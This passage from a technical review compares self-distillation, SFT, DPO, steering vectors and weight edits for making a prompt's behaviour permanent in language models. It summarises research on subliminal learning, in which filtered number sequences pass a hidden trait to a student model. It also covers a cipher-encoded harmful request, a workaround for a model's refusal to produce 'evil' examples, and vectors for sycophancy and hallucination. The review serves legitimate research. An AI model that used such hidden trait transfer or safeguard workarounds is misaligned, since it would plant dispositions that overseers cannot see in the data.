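The best-known comparison tests SFT on outside answers. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) used datasets of questions with worked answers, which they call demonstrations. Their SFT baseline was trained directly on the demonstrations. In their method, self-distillation fine-tuning, the teacher sees the question and its demonstration, while the student sees only the question. Training is on-policy. Their theory uses reverse KL, but they found that forward KL worked best.

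They trained Qwen2.5-7B on three tasks separately and measured forgetting as the average score on six general tests, which was 65.5 before training:

| Task | Accuracy before | After SFT | After self-distillation | General score after SFT | General score after self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
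| Medicine | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

Self-distillation learned more and forgot much less. The largest loss under SFT was in instruction following, where the score fell from 74.3 to 35.3 after the chemistry training. Shenfeld and colleagues also measured distance from the original model on the tool-use task. The SFT model was 1.26 nats away, compared with 0.68 for the teacher, which is the original model with a demonstration in its prompt. The teacher's figure shows that the target was close to the original model, but it doesn't measure how far the trained student moved.

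These results don't show how well SFT works on a model's own prompted answers, because GPT-4o wrote the chemistry demonstrations and the others came with their datasets. Training on outside answers can teach a model unwanted habits. In an experiment with the reasoning model Olmo-3-7B-Think, the medical demonstrations contained no long reasoning, and after SFT on them the model's average answer shrank from 4,612 tokens to 3,273 and its accuracy dropped from 31.2% to 23.5%. Self-distillation instead raised accuracy to 43.7% and kept most of the length.

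One of their experiments, on tool use, does isolate the effect of the text's source. They ran SFT on the teacher's own samples and ordinary off-policy distillation on the teacher's text. Both did better than SFT on the outside demonstrations but worse than training on the student's text. So part of SFT's deficit came from the demonstrations and part from training off-policy. The experiment covered only one task and measured only accuracy.

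On-policy training took about four times as long as SFT. On chemistry, it did worse than SFT at 3 billion parameters, but better by four points at 7 billion and seven at 14 billion. Small models are bad at using a demonstration, so they make poor teachers. The method also didn't work well for turning an ordinary model into one that reasons at length, which suggests that it may be weak when a prompt asks for a very different way of writing.

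Zhu and colleagues got a different result in October 2026. They compared SFT with Shenfeld and colleagues' self-distillation method on four tasks and four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and SFT had the higher average accuracy on every model. Llama-3.1-8B fared worst under self-distillation, falling from 52.6% to 35.1% on tool use. After tool-use training, self-distillation still preserved two to three points more general ability than SFT in three of the four models, but this may be because those models had learned less. The conflict between the two studies may come partly from their learning rates. Zhu and colleagues used the same rate for every method on a given model and task, while Shenfeld and colleagues searched for the best rate for each method. *Denser ≠ Better* also reports that on-policy self-distillation can fail to prevent forgetting, and can collapse on unfamiliar material.

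Zhu and colleagues' own method falls between SFT and distillation. It trains on the dataset's answers, as SFT does, but towards the probabilities of a teacher that can see the answer. Its average accuracy was 0.6 to 1.8 points higher than SFT's, a much smaller gain than distillation showed for facts.

### Forgetting depends on what the data leave out

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, study a simplified model with one old behaviour and one new one. Let w be the old behaviour's share of the model's output. If the two behaviours never overlap and the training data contain only the new one, the forward KL includes a term ln(1/(1 − w)). This term falls from 0.69 when w is a half to zero when w is zero, so training removes the old behaviour even if the model already performs both perfectly. In their analysis, reverse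 KL preserves the old behaviour.

But the two cases also differ in their targets, because the reverse-KL target still contains the old behaviour and the SFT data don't. The paper's equations show that when both methods aim at the same mixture of old and new behaviour, both learn the correct share of each. In this simple setting, the forgetting is caused by the lack of old examples in the SFT data, and adding them prevents it.

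Kujanpää and colleagues tried something similar on a real model. They made half of each training batch general instructions with no passage, and penalised any change from the original model on these. Llama-3-8B scored 38.3% on a test of general knowledge before training, 31.9% after SFT, 34.0% after distillation alone and 37.2% after distillation with the general instructions. A developer using SFT can do the same for a system prompt by adding questions that the prompt doesn't affect, paired with the model's ordinary answers.

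### What a rejected answer adds

SFT shows the model what to do, and preference training also shows it what to avoid. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on pairs of answers to the same question. To install a prompt's behaviour, the preferred answer y⁺ can come from the model with the prompt and the rejected answer y⁻ from the model without it. Open Character Training, a recipe for giving models a persona, uses pairs of this kind. The loss for one pair is

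−ln σ( β [ ln p_θ(y⁺|x)/p₀(y⁺|x) − ln p_θ(y⁻|x)/p₀(y⁻|x) ] )

Here p₀ is the original model without the prompt, σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the student may move from the original. The loss falls as the student raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. SFT reinforces everything in a prompted answer, including the grammar and the director's name. When the loss compares a pair of answers, much of what they share cancels out, leaving the difference the prompt made.

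In the film example, the preferred answer hedges and the rejected one is direct in 63% of pairs. The reverse is true in 3%, and in the remaining 34% both answers do the same thing, so the student learns nothing from them. When the answers differ, the hedging one is therefore preferred 21 times as often as the direct one. At the lowest possible loss, the student's odds of hedging are its original odds, 1 to 9, multiplied by 21^(1/β). With β = 1, the odds become 21 to 9, which is a probability of 0.7, exactly the teacher's. With β = 0.5, they become 49 to 1, or 98%. Developers often use values near 0.1, at which the student would hedge practically every time if training reached the lowest possible loss, though it usually stops well before then.

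In general, the optimum is

p_θ(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) × [ p(y|c,x) / p₀(y|x) ]^(1/β)

The ratio in brackets is the prompt's effect on each answer. Shenfeld and colleagues use the logarithm of the same ratio, with a demonstration as the context, to interpret self-distillation as a form of reinforcement learning. When β is below 1, DPO exaggerates the prompt's effect, which is a fault if the aim is a faithful copy but could be useful if the prompt has only a weak influence. The calculation assumes unlimited pairs and a student that can fit them perfectly, so it is a better guide to the direction in which DPO changes the student than to the result of a real training run.

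### Deliberative alignment and its successors

OpenAI used the SFT recipe on a large scale for its o-series models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. According to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the company first trained a model to be helpful, without any safety data. For each training conversation, it put the relevant part of its safety specification in the system prompt and generated reasoning and an answer. A second model with access to the specification filtered the results. OpenAI then deleted the system prompts, fine-tuned on the remaining examples, and finished with reinforcement learning.

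OpenAI wanted the model to learn the text of the specification as well as the behaviour. In its published example, a user asks in a simple cipher how to take payments the police can't trace. The o1 model decodes the message, works through what the policy forbids, and refuses. It reaches its answer by recalling the rule, although a developer would normally regard references to an absent policy as prompt artifacts.

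The company reported that o1 was better than GPT-4o and two competitors' models at resisting attempts to trick it, and that it refused fewer harmless requests. The comparison can't separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of reinforcement learning, or show how closely the trained model matched a model given the specification in its prompt.

In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) tested the approach on small open models, with separate models as teachers. Stronger teachers didn't reliably produce safer students. Fine-tuning also apparently made the students' old behaviour less likely without removing it. For many harmful requests that a student answered unsafely, at least five of eight new attempts were safe, and the unsafe answers tended to be those on which the student differed least from the original model. When Pathmanathan and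 Huang selected the attempt whose activations least resembled those of the original model, the success rate of attacks fell by 28% to 35% on three tests.

Several projects in 2026 kept a specification in the teacher's context but replaced SFT with on-policy distillation. In *PolicyAlign* (2026), the specification is a safety policy. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the teacher one context for harmful requests and another, which encourages helpfulness, for harmless ones. It also describes a quick way to check a prompt before training, by counting how often adding it turns the teacher's unsafe answers into safe ones. If the prompt seldom changes the teacher's answers, the student will learn little from it.

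Matching the teacher's probabilities can also make the student copy unwanted side effects of the prompt. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) found that a list of safety principles in the prompt made the teacher's answers short, cautious and alike, and traced a collapse in the student to this change. Its remedy is to first fine-tune the teacher on a mixture of principled and expressive answers. *EOPSA* (2026) describes a related problem, in which the instructions change the teacher's style so much that irrelevant words dilute the safety signal. It proposes training on only selected parts of the answer.

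## How is a prompt turned into a steering vector, and can the vector be made permanent?

Distillation and fine-tuning copy what a prompted model writes, while steering copies part of what happens inside the model as it writes. The developer records how the prompt changes the model's activations, averages the change over many answers to get a steering vector, and adds that vector to the activations when the model runs without the prompt.

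### From two prompts to one vector

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues extracted vectors for character traits such as sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with whatever they say) and a tendency to make things up. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, reuse their pipeline, which has six steps:

1. Write five instructions that ask for the trait, five that ask for its opposite, and 20 questions on which the trait could show.
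2. Have the model answer every question under every instruction, ten times each. This gives 1,000 answers on each side.
3. Have a second model score the answers, and drop those that are incoherent or don't follow their instruction.
4. At each layer, record the residual stream for every token of an answer and take the average.
5. Average these over all the answers on each side, and subtract the average for the opposite from the average for the trait.
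6. Choose a layer and a steering coefficient by trying several and scoring the steered answers.

Let D⁺ be the answers that show the trait, D⁻ the answers that show its opposite, and h(y) the average activation over answer y at the chosen layer. The steering vector is

v = (1/|D⁺|) Σ h(y) over D⁺ − (1/|D⁻|) Σ h(y) over D⁻

Real activations have thousands of numbers. Suppose they had only two, and that the developer wants a vector for admitting uncertainty. One prompt asks the model to say when it is unsure, and the other asks it to sound confident:

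| Question | Cautious prompt | Confident prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who directed an obscure film? | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| What is the capital of France? | (1, 4) | (1, 4) | (0, 0) |
| Do two rare drugs interact? | (4, 3) | (0, 1) | (4, 2) |
| Average | (2.67, 3) | (0.67, 2) | (2, 1) |

The vector is (2, 1). The software turns an activation of (1, 3) into (3, 4) with a coefficient of 1, and into (5, 5) with a coefficient of 2.

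The same questions follow both prompts, so the subtraction largely removes information about their topics, such as films or drugs, but it leaves in the side effects of the cautious prompt. If the first number tracks hedging and the second tracks answer length, this vector will make answers longer as well as more hesitant.

Prompting for a trait and for its opposite gives a large, clear difference in activations, but the unprompted model's activations usually lie between the two. If they lay exactly halfway, adding the difference with a coefficient of 0.5 would reproduce the trait prompt's average effect, and a coefficient of 1 would overshoot. A developer who wants to replace one particular prompt can instead subtract the unprompted model's activations from those under that prompt.

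The choice of layer matters because early layers may not yet represent the behaviour, and a vector added at a late layer has little remaining computation to influence. Heyman and Vandeputte measured how much each layer contributes to a prompt's effect. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, the layer that Chen and colleagues had chosen by trial was the last one with a strong contribution, or the one after it. The best place to add the vector seems to be the point where the prompt has had most of its effect.

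Coefficients from different papers aren't comparable, because they multiply vectors of different lengths. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of the confusion by scaling each vector so that a coefficient of 1 equals the gap between the two sides' averages. Finding a good coefficient normally takes hundreds of steered answers for each new vector, according to *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes training the coefficient together with the vector, so that tuning takes a single search for each layer of a model.

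### Which behaviours respond, and at what cost?

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, extracted vectors for 53 traits, tried coefficients from 0 to 2.5 on two open models, and used a judge model to score each trait from 0 to 100. They called a trait steerable if it scored below 70 by default and rose by at least 10 points at the highest coefficient, and natural if it scored 70 or more by default and barely moved.

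| Model | Steerable | Natural | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28 | 24 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 18 | 29 | 6 |

The largest gains were in exaggeration, hallucination and sycophancy, which the models' training had presumably discouraged. *PERSONA* (2026) describes the same limited room for improvement in traits that a model already shows, such as dependability. Epistemic humility, measured on questions from imaginary patients, was among the natural traits in both models. This is a little discouraging for the uncertainty example, though a model that sounds humble with a patient can still name the wrong film director without hedging.

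The pipeline also needs a model that will act out the trait. When the system prompt contained the word "evil", gpt-oss-20b refused to produce any examples, so there was nothing to average. Zeng and colleagues got around this by taking the vector from a fine-tuned version of the model and adding it to the original.

System prompts often ask for several things at once, and vectors don't always combine well. Zeng and colleagues added the vectors for all 171 pairs of 19 general traits to Qwen3-8B, each at full strength. Some pairs of steerable traits cancelled each other out, though this never happened when one of the two was already a default of the model. For a prompt that asks for both candour and sarcasm, one vector extracted from the whole prompt may be safer than two added together.

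Steering can also make a model less capable. Herbster and colleagues extracted an honesty vector from 50 scenarios in which Llama-3.3-70B had made a mistake and a system prompt told it either to admit the mistake or to deflect questions about it. They then told the model to deflect and added the vector. Its honesty scores recovered substantially, but constant steering made it do worse on tests of general ability and repeat itself in longer conversations.

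They preserved more of the models' general ability by steering selectively. Their two selective methods measure how far each token's activation already lies along the honesty direction and change only activations below a threshold. The better method preserved general ability well in both models they tested.

A larger coefficient eventually adds damage without adding much of the behaviour. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) raised the coefficient in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models' preference for answers with the target trait rose linearly at first and then flattened. Their ability to produce a coherent, relevant answer, with or without the trait, was highest near a coefficient of zero and fell from there. The researchers argue that activations normally stay within a limited region, and that later layers handle them badly once a vector has pushed them outside it. Scaling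 up LoRA and ordinary weight changes gave similar curves, so the trade-off isn't specific to steering vectors.

### How well does a constant vector imitate a prompt?

Heyman and Vandeputte measured a prompt's effect token by token. They ran the same answer through the model with the prompt and without it, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. Adding a constant vector can reproduce these differences only if two assumptions hold:

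- The differences all point in the same direction.
- They all have the same length.

In the two-number example, the first assumption holds but the second fails. The differences (2, 1), (0, 0) and (4, 2) lie on one line, but the prompt had no effect on the question about France and twice the average effect on the question about drugs. The vector (2, 1) is therefore the right strength for the film question but half as strong as it should be for the drug question. It also makes the model hedge about the capital of France.

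*Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues, 2025) builds on a proof that reproducing a prompt exactly takes a different change for every token. It shows that the plain average of those changes is the constant vector with the smallest total squared error. In the example, adding the average cuts that error from 25 to 10, although on the question about France it is worse than doing nothing.

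The second assumption fails in real models too. A sycophantic prompt changed Llama-3.2-3B's activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. The strong changes came at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn towards or away from flattery. Heyman and Vandeputte saw the same unevenness in other models and for other traits.

Their remedy is to compute a separate coefficient for each token from the activation itself:

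h → h + α λ(h) z, where λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

Here z is the steering direction, and w and b are learned numbers that determine how strongly to steer. In the example, z = (2, 1), w = (−1, −1) and b = 3 give coefficients of 1 for the film, 0 for France and 2 for the drugs. These reproduce the prompt's effect exactly. On real models, the researchers train z, w and b to make the steered activations match the prompted ones, using only answers in which the prompt worked.

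They compared the methods on three traits from the persona vectors work: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. To make the comparison fair, they estimated each method's trait score, out of 100, at the coefficient where its answers were as coherent as the prompted model's:

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
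| Token-specific, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Token-specific, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

The first row shows Chen and colleagues' method, run with their code. It reached about a third of the prompt's score on the Llama models and half on Qwen. Its scores rose to 46.1, 49.8 and 74.8 when the researchers accepted less coherent answers, with a coherence of 80 out of 100.

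Token-specific coefficients added 9 to 25 points when the methods steered one layer. Steering every layer helped more and left almost no difference between constant and token-specific steering, probably because later layers partly correct the uniform effect of a constant vector. When Heyman and Vandeputte added a constant vector at layer 16 of Llama-3.2-3B, the changes at layer 26 had begun to resemble the uneven pattern the prompt produces.

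On Qwen, both of the every-layer methods beat the prompt by about 12 points. This is a fault if the aim is to reproduce the prompt's effect, and it probably comes from training only on the prompt's successes. The activations are better evidence of fidelity. For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, token-specific steering at every layer produced activations close to the prompted ones. From layer 10 onwards, the difference was smaller than the difference between activations under differently worded sycophancy prompts. Adding the constant vector at one layer left that layer's activations further from the prompted ones than they were with no steering.

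The methods differed more on rules about format, such as writing without commas. Across four models, 11% to 19% of answers followed the rule with a trained constant vector at one layer, little better than the 7% to 12% with no steering. Token-specific steering at one layer reached 55% to 66%, and prompting reached 62% to 86%. Both kinds of steering used a fixed coefficient of 1 instead of a tuned one. For several rules, training hardly brought the steered activations closer to the prompted ones, which suggests that the first assumption also fails and that one direction isn't enough.

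AxBench, a benchmark that asks models to work given concepts into their answers, covers a wider range of targets. Scores run from 0 to 2 and combine the concept's presence with fluency and relevance:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector, one layer | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Trained constant vectors, every layer | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Token-specific, every layer | 0.871 | 1.120 |
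| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |

A prompt for calibrated uncertainty should act mainly where the model is about to state something it is uncertain about, so a constant vector at one layer is a poor match for it. Such a vector suits sycophancy and hallucination better, because a judge gives a high score to a model that shows these traits everywhere.

### Vectors that push the wrong way

These scores are averages, which can hide many individual failures. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested steering on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each question, they compared the model's raw scores for the answer that shows the behaviour and the answer that doesn't, with and without steering.

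The vectors raised the desired answer's score on average, but on about a third of the questions they lowered it relative to the other answer. That share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

Braun and colleagues also extracted each vector in seven ways. Some used prompts with an instruction, some used prompts with five worked examples, and some used prompts with the answer already filled in. They compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Sampling noise can't explain these differences, because two vectors extracted in the same way from a few hundred examples had a similarity above 0.99.

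The vectors pointed in very different directions but steered about equally well, and no extraction method was clearly best. This is good enough for someone who wants only the behaviour, but less good for fidelity, because two vectors with the same effect on one multiple-choice question may differ in all their other effects.

A developer can partly predict how reliable a vector will be before using it. Vectors worked better when the differences for individual examples pointed in similar directions, as they do in the two-number example, and when the activations for the two sides formed separate clusters. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis on the same model and questions, concludes that steering is unreliable for behaviours that no single direction represents well. The evidence comes from multiple-choice answers by one model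 released in 2023, so the exact proportions may not carry over to open-ended writing or newer models.

### Keeping the vector

The simplest way to make steering permanent is to have the software add the vector every time the model runs. The extra computation is negligible, and the developer can change the coefficient or switch the vector off. If someone later fine-tunes the model, the developer can extract a new vector from the fine-tuned model. But anyone who runs the same weights without that software gets the original model.

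A vector can also go into the model file. The last step of a transformer layer typically multiplies an input z by a matrix W, adds a fixed vector b called a bias if the model has one, and writes the result to the residual stream. Adding a steering vector straight afterwards gives

Wz + b + αv = Wz + (b + αv)

so replacing b with b + αv has exactly the same effect as steering. Xu and colleagues use this identity to treat steering as a small weight change. In a model with activations of 4,096 numbers, the new bias has 4,096 numbers, a sixteenth of the size of a rank-8 LoRA on one square matrix.

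Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, appear to contradict this when they write that a constant offset "cannot be absorbed into weights". They are talking about the matrices, and about those they are right. To absorb the vector, a new matrix W′ would have to satisfy W′z = Wz + αv for every input z. If z is zero, the left side is zero and the right side is αv, so no such matrix exists. The vector needs a bias, and some architectures don't have one in the right place. What can go where depends on the kind of edit:

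| Edit to the activation | Formula | Exact permanent form |
|---|---|---|
| Add a constant vector | h + αv | A bias |
| Amplify a direction d of length 1 | h + a d(d·h) | A new matrix, and a new bias if there is one |
| Any linear change plus a constant | Ah + c | A new matrix and a bias |
| Token-specific steering | h + αλ(h)z | Neither, because of the threshold in λ |

Glass and colleagues store amplification in the matrices by replacing W with W + a ddᵀW, which adds no computation at run time. Amplification can only strengthen whatever component along d an activation already has. In the two-number example, where d points along (2, 1), amplification with a = 1 turns (1, 3) into (3, 4), just as adding the vector did. It leaves (−1, 2) unchanged, because that activation has no component along d, and it pushes (−1, 1) in the direction opposite to d. In their experiment with brevity, amplification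 cut answers from 108 tokens to 61 on average across five models, but every test question still ended with a request to be brief. The experiment therefore shows that amplification can reinforce a prompt, but not whether it can replace one.

The method in the third row of the table is more flexible. *WAQS* (2026) derives an edit of this kind in which the push depends on the activation, and folds it into the weights in advance.

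A developer can add a bias to a model that has no suitable one, if the software running the model supports it. The bias's position also matters. Gemma 3, for example, rescales the output of its last matrix before writing it to the residual stream, which would change the size of a bias added before the rescaling. The developer would have to add the bias after the rescaling or correct for the change.

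The other option is an approximation, which requires a vector u such that u·z is close to 1 for every input z the layer normally receives. Adding αvuᵀ to W then adds αv(u·z), which is close to αv. The zero-input argument no longer matters, because a zero input never occurs in practice. Mazzawi and colleagues do something like this for Gemma 3, using a handful of examples to fit a change to the last matrix of each layer. They also change other matrices, so their results are for the whole procedure.

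With ten examples and no instruction, their edited 1-billion-parameter model rewrote toxic sentences so that 6.2% stayed toxic, compared with 6.7% for the original model with the instruction. Its rewrites were somewhat further in meaning from the reference versions. It named capitals correctly 47.6% of the time, compared with 79.0% with the instruction. When the researchers stored a made-up dictionary of 32 entries, the model answered 91% of queries correctly in the wordings used for fitting but only 43% in new wordings. These tests covered tasks and facts, but the drop with new wordings is a concern for dispositions too, because they have to persist however a prompt is worded.

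A matrix change such as αvuᵀ is also a LoRA of rank 1. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), which studies image generators, describes such a LoRA as a steering vector whose weight depends on the input. Instead of keeping the weight u·z near 1, training could make it large where the prompt acts strongly and small where it doesn't. This would put something like token-specific steering into an ordinary weight matrix, but without the threshold, so it might push some tokens in the wrong direction.

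A vector stored as a bias affects every token, so a bias can't be used for methods that steer only part of the text. For example, Bao and colleagues add their vector to a few tokens of the user's prompt and not to the answer. The answer still changes because later tokens attend to the altered ones, much as they would attend to a system prompt. Their vectors did better on AxBench than ones applied to the whole text, but using them permanently requires keeping the software that applies them.

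Finally, a developer can train a student on the steered model's outputs. This works like context distillation or SFT, but with a steered teacher instead of a prompted one, and it produces ordinary weights that need no added bias or special software. The developer can filter out answers in which the vector made the model repeat itself or shifted its behaviour in the wrong direction. The student will learn any faults that remain, such as needless hedging on simple factual questions. When a prompt already produces the behaviour well, training on the prompted model's answers avoids those faults. A steered teacher makes more sense when the prompt is too weak, or when the strength of the behaviour is easier to set with a coefficient than to describe in words.

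## Do the three methods change the model in the same way?

Distillation and fine-tuning change a model's weights, while steering changes its activations, but the effects inside the model are often similar. Fine-tuning a student on a prompted model's answers tends to shift the student's activations in the same direction as the prompt did, much as a steering vector would. The best evidence comes from experiments in which a student comes to favor cats after training on lists of numbers generated by a model prompted to love them.

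### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. They gave a teacher model a system prompt such as "You love cats" and had it continue short lists of arbitrary numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything besides numbers, removed the prompt, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the remaining answers. When asked for its favourite animal, this student often answered "cat".

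The procedure is SFT on prompted answers, except that the answers have no visible connection to the prompt. A student trained on hedged answers may learn to hedge just by copying phrases. When the training data is numbers, there are no phrases to copy, so the student's preference must come from some trace that the prompt left in the teacher's choice of numbers.

Only a close copy of the teacher seems able to pick up this trace. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers generated by a cat-loving Qwen2.5-7B. After training, a copy of the same model answered "cat" 68% of the time, up from 2%. For Qwen2.5 models of four other sizes, the rate changed by less than four percentage points. A student fine-tuned on a different model's answers therefore probably picks up little through this hidden route and has to learn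 from the visible content of the text.

### The prompt's vector and the student's vector

Blank and colleagues measured what the prompt did to the teacher and what training did to the student. Let h₀ be an activation in the original model and h₁ the same activation in the trained student. Let c be the cat prompt, n a neutral system prompt, and x a request for numbers. The two vectors are

v_teacher = average over x of [ h₀(c, x) − h₀(n, x) ]

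v_student = average over x of [ h₁(n, x) − h₀(n, x) ]

The teacher vector is an ordinary steering vector made from a prompt. The student vector is the average change that fine-tuning made, with no cat prompt anywhere.

The students were copies of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, trained with a rank-8 LoRA on 10,000 answers. Over the first 1,000 training steps, the change in the student grew steadily more similar to the teacher vector for every trait, as measured by cosine similarity. The similarity stayed near 0.1 for a student trained on numbers from a neutral prompt. Some of the overlap could come from effects that all the prompts share, so the researchers also subtracted the average over traits from each vector. Each student's vector still resembled its own teacher's and was nearly orthogonal to most of the others.

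They then tested whether these vectors cause the preference. Adding the student vector to the original model made it name the animal much more often. Resetting the trained student's activations along that direction to their original values removed more than half of the effect. When they removed the teacher vector from the prompted model as it wrote its numbers, students trained on those numbers learned almost no preference. When they instead added the teacher vector to an unprompted model, its numbers did pass the preference on. The results were similar when the teacher wrote code or paraphrased ordinary text.

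A single direction can carry much of the preference, but the researchers chose the layer and coefficient separately for each test, and no one fixed setting reproduces the student. The vector also accounts for the numbers less well than for the love of cats. Putting the cat prompt in context lowered the original model's loss on the teacher's numbers by 0.141 per token, while adding the teacher vector at one token position lowered it by 0.045, about a third as much.

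### Prompts that did not transfer

Some animal preferences transferred well to students and others didn't transfer at all. Blank and colleagues extracted teacher vectors for 16 animals, steered the original model with each one, and recorded how often it named the animal. They also trained a separate student for each animal. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering success and transfer to the student had a correlation of 0.752. Steering never made the model name raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and the students didn't acquire those preferences either. Peacocks were an exception because steering worked well but the student needed ten passes over the data instead of two. Steerability also predicted transfer in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B.

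If a vector captures a prompt poorly, the student therefore doesn't learn the prompted disposition from the numbers. It could still learn the disposition from ordinary answers, because a student can learn a love of frogs from sentences about frogs.

The researchers also replaced the prompted teachers with steered ones, using vectors for traits such as happiness, concision and talking like a pirate, along with some random vectors. The students always learned to shift their activations in the direction of the teacher's vector, even when it was random, but their behaviour changed noticeably only if the vector itself had a strong effect on behaviour. Blank and colleagues call this process steering vector distillation, and regard subliminal learning as the special case in which a meaningful vector is distilled through meaningless training text.

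All these students were trained by SFT. Context distillation on the same text pushes the weights in the same direction on average, so it would probably install a similar vector, but these experiments don't test that.

### Why LoRA and the optimiser matter

With prompted teachers, Blank and colleagues found subliminal learning when they trained with LoRA but not when they trained all the weights. With steered teachers, full fine-tuning installed the vector, though less strongly and less consistently than LoRA did. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also reports no transfer under full fine-tuning, and finds the strongest transfer at intermediate LoRA ranks.

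More recently, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer fell steadily as the rank went up. With 25,800 number sequences, a student with a rank-1 LoRA named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned one.

But low rank is only one way to get the effect. Feng and colleagues also trained a rank-256 LoRA on 10,000 sequences, and it barely acquired the preference. When they added a penalty on large weights, it did at least about as well as a rank-8 LoRA trained without the penalty. More distinct examples also helped, although full fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude more of them than a rank-2 LoRA. The researchers suggest that all these choices favour simple solutions, and that a love of cats is a simple way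 for the model to fit the numbers.

They found a milder version of the pattern with ordinary text. Teacher models that preferred, say, the United Kingdom answered everyday instructions, and filters removed any answer that referred to it. LoRA students still picked up more of the preference than fully fine-tuned ones, at every rank. Many of the small-model experiments on prompted behaviour use LoRA, so those experiments may make fine-tuning look more like steering than it would be at a company that trains all the weights.

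The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also affects whether the student acquires the teacher's preference. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam, the usual choice for language models, rescales the steps so that weights with very large gradients don't dominate. Blank and colleagues found that the gradients on the teacher's numbers had a small but consistent component along the teacher vector. Under SGD, a few LoRA weights with huge gradients outweighed this component, and the student learned the numbers about as well without acquiring the preference. Feng and colleagues got transfer with SGD by using more data, so Adam makes transfer easier but isn't strictly necessary.

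### Constant vectors in other kinds of fine-tuning

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported vectors in models fine-tuned without a prompted teacher. The paper covers cases in which a model draws on facts that its training data only imply. For example, a model trained to pick the risky option in many scenarios will describe itself as a risk-taker.

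Researchers trained a LoRA on a single layer of Gemma 3 12B and looked at what it added to the layer's output at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage. The additions nearly all lay along one line, with cosine similarities close to 1 or −1. The researchers then made a steering vector from the average addition. On one task, identifying an unnamed mathematical function, this vector matched the LoRA in early layers, though its results varied more and it generalised less well.

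Vectors trained from scratch did as well as LoRA or better on three tasks: risk preferences, unnamed functions and unnamed cities. For the functions and cities, the vector was added only at the code name, rather than throughout the text. Vectors trained for the same function from different random starting points pointed in quite different directions, so, as with vectors extracted from different prompts, different changes to the model can produce the same behaviour.

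Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, tried constant vectors on a harder problem. They used reinforcement learning to improve models at school mathematics, training either all the weights, a rank-4 LoRA, or one vector per layer and nothing else. These are the percentages of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of word problems, after training on problems of the same kind:

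| Model | Before | One vector per layer | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |

The vectors achieved between 88% and 100% of the gain from training all the model's parameters. Much of the improvement in the first and third rows probably comes from learning the required answer format, since the untrained models score close to zero in those rows.

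The blog post *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* describes a similar experiment on something closer to a disposition. Vectors trained for each layer of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with no assistant training, made it behave like an assistant. In a small informal test, it came close to the official assistant version but was worse at ending its responses.

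These two experiments show that constant vectors can do much of what fine-tuning does, but determining whether ordinary fine-tuning works that way requires looking at the algebra.

### Where a weight change and a vector agree

As explained earlier, adding a steering vector to a layer's output is the same as changing its bias b. Xu and colleagues put this edit and changes to the layer's matrix W into one formula, where z is the input:

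Wz + b → (W + m₁ΔW)z + (b + m₂Δb)

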